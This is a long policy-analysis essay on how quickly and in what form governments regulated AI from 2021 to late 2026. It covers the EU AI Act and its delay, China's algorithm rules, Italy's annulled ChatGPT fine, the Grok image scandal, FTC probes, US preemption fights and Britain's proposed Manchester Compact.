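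Because the draft had no rules for models without a particular purpose, a company that trained a large language model and sold access to it could argue that the duties fell on its customers, who chose how to use it. EU governments knew about the gap before ChatGPT came out. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the Council, proposed stating that putting a general-purpose system on the market did not by itself bring it under the Act. France, which chaired next, proposed some duties for such systems in May 2022.

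So when ChatGPT appeared, legislators had been arguing about general-purpose AI for a year, and they could attach new duties to an existing system of fines, supervisors and conformity checks. In 2023 they needed to add a chapter (later the rules for AI models), which is much less work than drafting a whole act.

The EU looks much slower if we count from the draft of the AI Act. Negotiators took almost 32 months to reach a political agreement on it, about twice the 16 months they took for the Digital Services Act. The agreement came soon after ChatGPT's release mostly because the EU had started 19 months before the release.

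#### China's earlier rules

China could reuse its earlier work most easily because its rules were already binding. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which posts or products people see, took effect on 1 March 2022. A company whose algorithm could sway public opinion had to file details in a government registry within ten working days of starting the service. Rules on synthetic media followed in January 2023 and required providers to label AI-made content that might mislead people and to check users' identities.

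The Interim Measures of August 2023 require providers of generative AI to file their algorithms under the 2022 procedure and to label images and video according to the synthetic media rules. The regulator already ran the registry, so it could publish draft rules for chatbots in April 2023 without first creating a way to supervise them.

#### Canada's unused head start

Preparation does not guarantee speed. Canada had a bill ready and the same surge of public attention as Europe, but it passed no law. The government introduced the AI bill in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. The bill dealt with "high-impact" systems and left much of the detail to later regulations. In 2023 the government proposed amendments for general-purpose systems, much as the EU did. The bill was still in committee when the prime minister suspended Parliament in January 2025, which ended it.

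### Italy and the limits of an old power

Italy's Garante could stop ChatGPT within 120 days because the GDPR already let it limit a company's use of personal data. Liguori and Foco identify the provision as Article 58(2)(f) and note that the authority imposed the limit temporarily, while it continued its investigation. OpenAI had 20 days to explain what it had done to comply. The authority only had to show that OpenAI seemed to be breaking rules that apply to anyone who handles personal data, not that ChatGPT was dangerous.

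The Garante had also used the same power on 2 February 2023, in an urgent order against the American developer of Replika, an AI companion app.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the Italian Garante's 2023 ban on ChatGPT with concrete results, since OpenAI took only weeks to make the main changes the regulator wanted. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states also opened investigations that year, coordinated by a European task force. By March 2026, none of the other authorities had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period.

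In November 2024 Italy's Garante issued its final decision, fining OpenAI €15 million, partly for training on personal data without first identifying a legal basis and for failing to report a data breach in March 2023. It also ordered the company to run a six-month public information campaign. On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the whole decision.

The ruling depended on which country's authority was in charge. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its main European base in one member state deals mainly with that state's authority on cross-border matters. OpenAI had no such base when it released ChatGPT, so every national authority could act. Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, twenty days after the Garante had notified the company of formal proceedings. The judge at the Tribunale di Roma (2026) accepted that Italy had started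 the case lawfully but held that it should then have passed the case to Ireland.

The Garante replied that it had sent Ireland the continuing breaches and kept only those that had ended. The judge found no legal basis for the distinction, and objected that an authority would have to examine the merits of a case to find out whether it had jurisdiction. The judge did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

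*Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique on the European Law Blog, argues that Ireland may have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish base. If so, nobody can now punish what happened at the launch. The Chinese developer DeepSeek could escape pending fines in about a dozen countries by setting up a European office before the authorities decide. The critique suggests that the question may need to go to the EU's Court of Justice.

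After the ruling, a national authority can still stop a chatbot within days, but a penalty imposed two years later may fail. The judge noted that the GDPR still allows authorities to take provisional measures when they see an urgent need to protect people, although that exception did not apply to the fine.

### Grok, January 2026

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X. Around the start of January 2026, users had it produce large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children. Sun (2026), in *Top 10 enforcement patterns in AI regulation (July 2026 update)*, reports that more than a dozen jurisdictions reacted almost simultaneously.

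- 5 January: the British media regulator, Ofcom (2026), contacted X, and a week later it opened a formal investigation.
- 10–11 January: Indonesia and Malaysia restricted access to Grok until it had effective safeguards, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Grok Nudify Controversy Is Another Example* recounts.
- 14 January: X announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people in revealing clothing, according to Tech Policy Press, which tracked responses from Australia to Brazil.
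- 26 January: the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks, as The Herald (2026) reported. It had already ordered X to keep all documents on Grok.

California's attorney general also opened an investigation of xAI. British ministers quickly brought a criminal offence on such images into force, and they did not need a new vote because Parliament had already passed it.

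Several of these existing laws were quite new. Ofcom used the Online Safety Act of 2023, and the Commission used the Digital Services Act of 2022. Governments had written both after years of complaints about social media, so earlier regret had produced laws that regulators could use when a chatbot caused harm on a social network. Von der Leyen said the EU would not leave child protection and consent to "Silicon Valley", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and the EU now had a law it could use to enforce that position.

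The case was also unusually easy. Hardly anyone defended the images, the victims were identifiable, and many countries had already banned sexual images made without consent. Measuring from the scandal also makes the response look faster than it was. Governments had known about the capability for more than six years, since an app that made fake nude pictures of women caused an outcry in 2019. Some of the dozen responses were only demands for information.

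Existing law also had gaps. Ofcom could investigate X because users share posts there, but Sun reports that the regulator judged xAI to be outside its jurisdiction. The law firm Katten explains that the Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot that interacts only with its own user, cannot search several websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. Other regulators relied on privacy law. In June, five months after the scandal began, Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok's image generator had violated privacy law.

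### The FTC

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has had power over unfair or deceptive business practices since 1938. In April 2023, the FTC and three other American agencies announced that they would apply existing laws to AI. FTC chair Lina Khan said, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." That July, less than eight months after ChatGPT's release, the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI about its data security and false statements the chatbot had made about people.

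In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation, begun that summer, of possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

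The FTC can thus obtain information that no federal AI statute requires developers to hand over, but it can act on that information only under consumer protection law. It may be able to punish a company for deceiving customers by exaggerating its safeguards, but it may have no power over a company that honestly describes a dangerous model, at least until the model injures someone.

### Regulatory debt

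Ramzanali and Lenhart call the downside of this approach "regulatory debt". They adapt the term from "technical debt", which software engineers take on when they use a shortcut to finish a product on time. The programmer Ward Cunningham coined that term in 1992 to explain to his boss why his team kept rewriting its code. Each feature built on a poor foundation takes more work than the last, until the engineers have to stop and rebuild.

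Governments build up regulatory debt when they rely on laws written for other purposes and industries instead of passing laws suited to the technology. Ramzanali and Lenhart call the export controls on Anthropic's models a recent example. They also trace the debt back several decades, to American governments that never dealt with market concentration and surveillance in search, cloud computing and social media. AI companies now train on data from those markets and sell through them, so a law for a few frontier developers would leave the older problems in place. They want Congress to create an expert agency with authority over safety testing, competition and data protection.

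Italy's experience supports part of the criticism. Privacy law gave the Garante no authority over a model's dangerous abilities, and a rule about where companies have their offices later undid the fine.

However, Cunningham recognised that some debt is worth taking on. The Garante would not have protected Italians better in 2023 by waiting for the AI Act. Brookings distinguishes old abuses that AI makes easier, such as fraud and discrimination, from online harms that governments never controlled and from risks that are new to AI. Existing statutes cover the old abuses fairly well, so an AI law that repeated those statutes would add little.

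Privacy law may also be a lasting basis for AI regulation. Sun's tracker of AI regulation has more than 1,825 entries on privacy, data protection and cybersecurity, from 133 jurisdictions, compared with about 240 on copyright. Binding rules on automated decisions, such as who gets a loan, are coming mainly through privacy law, while Colorado has postponed its AI act and the European Commission has proposed delaying parts of the EU's. The drawbacks of relying on existing law are most serious for frontier models, where the main danger may have nothing to do with personal data or misled customers.

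### Why the same powers were slow on social media

European regulators lacked the same powers for most of Facebook's history. The GDPR took effect in May 2018, fourteen years after Facebook's launch. Before that, national privacy laws often carried small penalties. Britain could fine Facebook only £500,000 over Cambridge Analytica, because the events took place under the old law.

The Garante did act quickly against a social network once it had the GDPR. DW's *Italy targets TikTok after death of child* (2021) reported that a ten-year-old girl in Sicily died in January 2021, allegedly after taking part in a "blackout" challenge on TikTok. Within days of her death, the Garante barred TikTok from processing the data of any user whose age it could not establish. On 3 February the Garante announced that TikTok would ask every Italian user for their date of birth again and remove those under 13.

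The authority later used the same kind of order on ChatGPT, but TikTok had its main European base in Ireland. According to IAPP's *Garante orders TikTok to block users who cannot be age verified* (2021), the ban was to last only until 15 February, after which the case would go to the Irish regulator. Facebook was based there too, so other countries' authorities could do little on their own. Italy could act quickly against OpenAI partly because the company had no main European base for more than 14 months after it released ChatGPT, which left it open to action by every national authority.

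Blocking ChatGPT in 2023 was also a smaller step than blocking a major social network. ChatGPT was four months old, and few Italians relied on it. Shutting down Facebook in 2018 would have cut off tens of millions of people from their friends and many businesses from their customers. When the Garante acted against TikTok, it limited its order to users of uncertain age.

None of this explains the FTC's speed, because its power over deceptive practices was decades old when Facebook launched. The agency reached its first settlement with Facebook almost eight years after that launch, but started investigating OpenAI less than eight months after ChatGPT's release. This comparison overstates the gap, since a settlement comes later than the opening of a case, but a privacy group's formal complaint about Facebook reached the FTC only in December 2009, almost six years after the launch. By 2023 the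 agency had fined Facebook five billion dollars for breaking the terms of that first settlement, and its staff had spent over a decade on online privacy cases. That experience and the regret that came with it are a plausible reason for its quicker start on AI, though ChatGPT's fame would have drawn its attention anyway.

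## Where the explanations part: timing, countries and the retreat of 2025–26

In 2023 experts, voters, companies, security officials and regretful legislators were all pressing for some response to AI, so every explanation accounts about equally well for the speed of that year's measures. They differ more on other technologies, countries that faced the same products, and 2025, when several governments pulled back.

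### Five technologies side by side

The entries for causes in this table are judgements, and someone else could reasonably fill in several cells differently. Speed is the time from a technology's public debut to the first binding rule, unless the cell names a later rule.

| | Expert alarm | Public attention | Industry requests for rules | Security framing | Law already in hand | Speed | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
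| Frontier AI | Strong in 2023, though experts disagreed | Very high within weeks | Within six months | Strong, starting before ChatGPT | Privacy law, an EU draft, Chinese algorithm rules | Under a year in China, under three in the EU | Duties on companies in China and the EU, orders and pledges in the US |
| Genetic engineering | Strong, from the inventors | Low until the rules appeared | None | Weak | Conditions on research grants | Three years in the US, 18 for European law | Laboratory rules, then consent for each release |
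| The internet | Weak | High by 1995, over pornography | For protection from lawsuits | Encryption only | A telecommunications bill under way | Under three years | An indecency ban that soon fell, and a lasting liability shield |
| Social media | Late | Enormous, but slow to build | After 15 years | Late, over TikTok | Consumer law, weak privacy law | 14 years | Pledges and settlements, then duties on content |
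| Cryptocurrency | Weak | In bursts, with the price | After 13 years | Crime and sanctions | Money-laundering law | Four years, or 16 for European market rules | An old law first, then licences |

A response counts as fast here if some government had a binding rule in force within about three years. AI, genetic engineering and the internet meet that standard, cryptocurrency narrowly misses it, and social media misses it by more than a decade. A cause is necessary if every fast case has it, and sufficient if every case that has it is fast.

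Public attention was neither necessary nor sufficient for governments to act quickly. NIH issued its genetic engineering guidelines on the day Cambridge's public hearing opened, before most of the public argument about the research. Facebook had a billion users for years without a general law regulating it.

Industry requests do not explain how quickly governments acted either. There was hardly a biotechnology industry to request rules in 1975. Facebook and Coinbase asked for rules too late to get one within three years of their technology's debut, but they did not get one quickly after asking either.

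Fast action did not require a security threat, since the organisers of the Asilomar conference left weapons off the agenda. Such a threat often produces a quick measure against a particular product or customer, such as a sanction or an export control, but it did not lead to general rules for social media or cryptocurrency.

Expert alarm was not necessary, because Congress legislated on the internet without it. Recombinant DNA and frontier AI, the two technologies whose inventors raised an early alarm, both got binding rules within about three years, so the table cannot show that alarm was insufficient. But alarm was not enough to produce a statute from Congress, which passed none of the recombinant DNA bills and has passed no general law on frontier AI.

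Existing law comes closest to being necessary for moving fast. In each fast case, officials had either a power they could use without a vote or a bill already moving that they could amend. But almost any government has some statute or bill it could stretch to cover a new technology, so this finding is close to true by definition. Existing law was also not enough on its own, since the FTC had its power over deceptive practices throughout Facebook's early years.

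Five cases cannot prove much, because five causes that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways, and five cases can cover at most five of them. Changing one or two cells in the table could reverse a conclusion. The cases are also not independent, since regret over social media is one of the proposed causes of the response to AI. All five are famous technologies that governments eventually regulated in some way, so the table leaves out any that alarmed a few experts and then faded.

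A better test would apply one coding method to perhaps thirty technologies, including drones, nanotechnology and others that governments mostly ignored. It would choose every starting date the same way and use one definition of a binding rule. Ideally, the people judging the causes would not know how long each government took to act, because it is easy to find alarm or pressure in the record when someone already knows that a law followed.

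### Five governments, the same chatbots

China, the EU, the United States, Britain and Japan faced much the same AI products but responded very differently. China issued binding rules on content, the EU passed a statute, the US president signed an executive order that his successor repealed, and Britain set up a testing institute without a statutory basis.

Japan relied on soft law longest. Its privacy regulator warned OpenAI in June 2023 about collecting sensitive data but left ChatGPT running. That October, the government led the G7 to agree on voluntary principles and a code of conduct for developers. In May 2025 parliament passed an AI law under which companies are expected to cooperate with the government but face no fines.

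The scientists' letters and ChatGPT's fame reached all five governments, so neither can explain these differences without help from something domestic.

The government's wish to control information explains much of China's approach. Chatbots give millions of people private answers that no editor has checked, which is a serious problem for a government that decides what may be published. The other four had no such motive. This motive explains why China issued the Interim Measures quickly and why they cover only models offered to the public, since other models cannot spread forbidden ideas to the public. China has moved more slowly where censorship is not at stake. The State Council, its cabinet, included a general AI law in its 2023 legislative plan, but its 2025 plan no longer listed one.

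Existing regulators explain less about which governments acted than they seem to. Italy used the GDPR to block ChatGPT. Authorities in most other EU countries did not, and neither did Britain's privacy regulator, although Britain had kept nearly the same law after leaving the EU. All of them had the legal power to act, so the choice depended on the officials in charge.

A strong home industry should make a government more reluctant to regulate. The EU fits this pattern because it had few frontier developers to protect, and France turned against binding rules on models in the year Mistral was founded. The United States under Trump also fits. But China, which has the second-strongest AI industry, issued binding rules first, although its agencies softened them. Japan is the opposite exception. It has no leading frontier developer, but its rules are among the lightest because its government wanted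 companies to adopt AI and hoped to attract foreign developers.

The type of government is the most surprising of the four, because the EU passed the first statute and Britain has not passed one. Political scientists often count veto players, the people or bodies whose consent a new law requires, and that count would have put Britain first and the EU among the last. A British prime minister with a secure majority faces few veto players. An EU law needs a proposal from the Commission and then the agreement of Parliament and a large majority of member states, and an American law usually needs the House, sixty senators and the president. Since British ministers faced so few obstacles, the lack of a statute suggests that they did not want one enough to pass it.

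The EU also had a stronger reason to legislate because, with no army and a small budget, it acts mainly through law. Its treaty lets it replace differing national rules with common ones for the single market, and it used that power to pass the AI Act and later to amend it. The type of government does help explain the form that action took. American presidents issued orders because Congress would not act.

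Drafting records would show much more than these comparisons. EU negotiators work from tables that set each institution's text side by side, so a researcher can see when a clause on general-purpose models first appeared and who proposed it. The public can begin requesting Biden's White House papers in January 2030. Britain normally releases government files after twenty years, and China may never release the relevant ones. Interviews with officials could fill the gap sooner, but officials remember events differently, as the conflicting accounts of Rishi Sunak's meeting with AI executives in May 2023 show.

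### The American repeal and the fight over state laws

Trump repealed Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, which told officials to review the actions taken under Biden's order and undo any that hindered American leadership in AI. Companies no longer had to report large training runs. The US AI Safety Institute survived, but in June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

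The administration and its allies in Congress then tried to preempt state AI laws, meaning to override or block them with a national law or order. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senators tried to save the measure by tying it to federal broadband funding, but the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill, without success.

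On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), complains of 50 different regulatory regimes and calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. A president cannot repeal a state's law, so Trump ordered officials to put pressure on states in other ways:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
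- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband programme.
- Other agencies were to consider withholding grants from states unless they agreed not to enforce such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.
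- The FTC was to explain when a state law that forces a model to alter "truthful outputs" conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive practices.

Trump also asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would override state AI laws. It could not override otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most aspects of data centres, or how state governments buy and use AI.

The plan moved slowly. The list was due on 11 March 2026, but the Commerce Department had still not published it when the law firm Jenner & Block wrote *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that spring. The delay also held up the communications commission, whose 90 days were to start only when the list was published.

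The administration did join one lawsuit. Elon Musk's company xAI had sued Colorado over a law against "algorithmic discrimination", the only state law that Trump's order mentions specifically. On 24 April the Justice Department asked to intervene, alleging that the law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It objected that the law required companies to prevent unintended differences in how their products affect people of different races and sexes, but exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quotes an assistant attorney general who called such requirements "woke DEI ideology". The argument has little to do with frontier safety, and Jenner & Block note that the government's complaint does not discuss effects on other states, one of the main grounds the order had suggested for challenging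 state laws.

The American retreat was limited to the federal government, and states kept legislating on frontier models. California's SB 53 took effect three weeks after Trump signed the order, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month as the order. Illinois went further than either state by requiring audits.

The 2025 proposal would have removed state AI rules without replacing them. By the summer of 2026, drafts in Congress offered federal rules in exchange for preemption. The House draft that Roll Call described in June would place federal duties on large developers and bar state laws on model development for three years. A Senate draft went further on both. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government stop unsafe releases, and override state AI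 laws.

### Europe's delay

The EU postponed the part of its AI Act that covers high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed the delay on 19 November 2025. Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, 2026), and the final version is dated 8 July. It entered into force on 27 July (Future of Life Institute, *AI Act Documents*), six days before the first high-risk duties were due to begin.

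| Part of the AI Act | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-made content, for generators already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

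The duties on high-risk uses will now start five years and two days after ChatGPT's release and more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to missing technical standards and to member states that had not yet set up their supervisors. The Act lets a company presume it complies if it follows an official European standard, so firms without one would have had to guess what the law required. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service has since updated, supports the part of this explanation about standards. The two European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first finished standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026.

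Critics doubt that the extra time will solve much because, in their view, the EU delayed the duties without reducing them. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and finds the changes "more cosmetic than real", despite the talk of simplification and competitiveness.

Some changes did reduce companies' obligations. Companies must now take measures to help their staff understand AI, but no longer have to ensure that they do. Industrial machinery moved to its own safety law, and slightly larger companies gained some of the relief that small firms already had.

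The same regulation also made the Act stricter. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned the sale in the EU of AI systems intended to make realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or sexual images of children. The ban also covers general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has no adequate safeguards. Legislators added the ban after the Grok scandal in January, which broke about six weeks after the Commission proposed the regulation. They also gave the Commission direct supervision of AI systems built into the largest online platforms, such as Grok in X. EU legislators could still act within months when the harm was obvious and a suitable bill was open.

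### Britain's missing bill

Britain had less to undo because it had never passed an AI law. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and the new government repeated the promise that July. Ministers then kept putting off the bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that they were delaying it partly to stay in line with the Trump administration, and by that summer they were talking about a broader bill that would also cover copyright.

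One government had a large majority, a manifesto promise to legislate on AI, a testing institute with expertise, and few companies to regulate. Procedural obstacles are therefore less likely to explain its failure to legislate than most other governments' failures.

### What had changed by 2025

Experts were still warning about AI in January 2025, the month of Trump's repeal, when Yoshua Bengio and about a hundred others published an international scientific report on AI risks that governments had commissioned at Bletchley. Half of American adults told the Pew Research Center in 2025 that they were more concerned than excited about AI, nearly the same share as in August 2023. Regret over social media was as common as ever, and governments had more AI laws than in 2023. If any of these causes were enough to drive policy, federal rules should have survived.

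The simplest explanation for the American repeal is the change in party control. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal Biden's order, and Trump did so on his first day in office. Company leaders had also changed their position. They had called for licensing in 2023 but were now warning senators about delays. It is harder to tell whether they influenced Trump or adjusted to him.

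Rivalry with China was already strong in 2023, but it later became an argument for a different policy. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model close to the American frontier on the day of the repeal. The release came too late to cause the repeal, but it made later warnings about losing the race more persuasive.

Party control cannot explain Europe's delay, since Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission both when it proposed the Act and when it proposed the postponement. European politicians had become much more worried about competitiveness, especially after Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, published a report on the subject in September 2024. The missing standards also contributed to the delay, but they probably don't fully explain it. General-purpose models had no official standards either, and the Commission had not requested any by October 2026, yet the duties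 for those models began on time. Their developers did have a code of practice to follow, so the comparison is at most suggestive.

Who would bear the cost may better explain why the European retreat largely spared frontier AI. The high-risk duties would fall on companies all over Europe, from makers of hiring software to manufacturers of lifts, and each company can complain to its own government. The duties on the most capable models fall on a handful of developers, most of them foreign. Legislators postponed the high-risk duties but kept those on the most capable models, which fits the idea that a concentrated industry is easier to regulate.

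### The turn in late 2026

By the middle of 2026 governments had begun to reverse the retreat. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes the order of 2 June, which introduced voluntary government reviews before release, as a clear break with the administration's earlier policy. The president and his party were the same as in 2025, but new evidence showed that models could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks, which supports the national security explanation. The shift was limited, however. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when the White House presented the order and accord in September, the vice-president praised the administration for working with companies instead of regulating them.

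#### Burnham's compact

Prime Minister Andy Burnham had planned since at least September to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to broker an agreement on AI. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented the country as an honest broker. On 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", at which AI could improve itself with little or no human involvement.

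The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for the proposed Manchester Compact:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI does good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

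Burnham also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered other countries the AI Security Institute's help. The institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

Experts seem to have had a large part in this. Burnham said he had drawn on conversations with the institute and with the heads of AI laboratories, including Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis two days earlier. He asked the institute to publish its briefing letter to him, in which it warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Sunak had to bring such experts in from outside in 2023, but by 2026 they were civil servants with three years of test results. One lasting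 effect of the first wave of warnings was therefore that the government had its own permanent experts to issue the second.

A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before had also focused ministers' attention on the issue. Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. The domestic measures he announced dealt mostly with this kind of threat. They included £500 million for testing frontier models and strengthening cyber defences, and a bill that would require essential services and data centres to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

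Burnham proposed a compact among G20 members instead of announcing an AI bill. The compact will be harder to agree on, because it needs the consent of both the United States and China, while a British law needs only Parliament's approval. Britain has now twice responded to alarming advice with an international meeting and more money for its institute.

#### The new Congress

In the United States, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and AI became an issue in the contest for Senate Democratic leader. John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two candidates that the Senate was acting "too slowly" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He suggested a select committee on AI and asked colleagues to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones without human control. One candidate, Chris Van Hollen, replied with a plan for mandatory independent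 evaluation of leading AI companies, legal liability for developers and a joint committee of both chambers, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026).

Public attention was again part of the reason. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, cite exit polls in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Because the question combined AI with data centres, some of those voters may have been thinking of their electricity bills. Hickok and Rotenberg blame part of the earlier failure on Chuck Schumer, the other candidate, who as majority leader in 2023 held much of the Senate's work on AI behind closed doors.

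The Democrats' new majority is still too small to legislate alone. Hickenlooper expected them to hold at most 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 that most bills need and eleven short of the 67 needed to override a presidential veto. If Congress still passes a general law on frontier AI in 2027, Republican opposition must have been a weaker obstacle than it looked. If the House passes one but it fails in the Senate or Trump vetoes it, party control will remain the best explanation for the lack of a federal statute.

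Lobbying records could help separate the companies' influence from the president's own preferences. American lobbyists must report every quarter how much they spent and which bills they worked on, but not what they asked for. Senior European officials publish lists of their meetings with lobbyists, but these lists have a similar gap. The drafts of the EU's postponement are more useful because researchers can compare the Commission's text of November 2025, Parliament's amendments of 26 March 2026 and the final regulation with what companies wrote to each institution in between. If new wording closely follows a company's submission, lobbying becomes the more likely cause. If the delay was already in the Commission's internal drafts when the standards bodies missed their second deadline, the official reason is more credible than its critics think.
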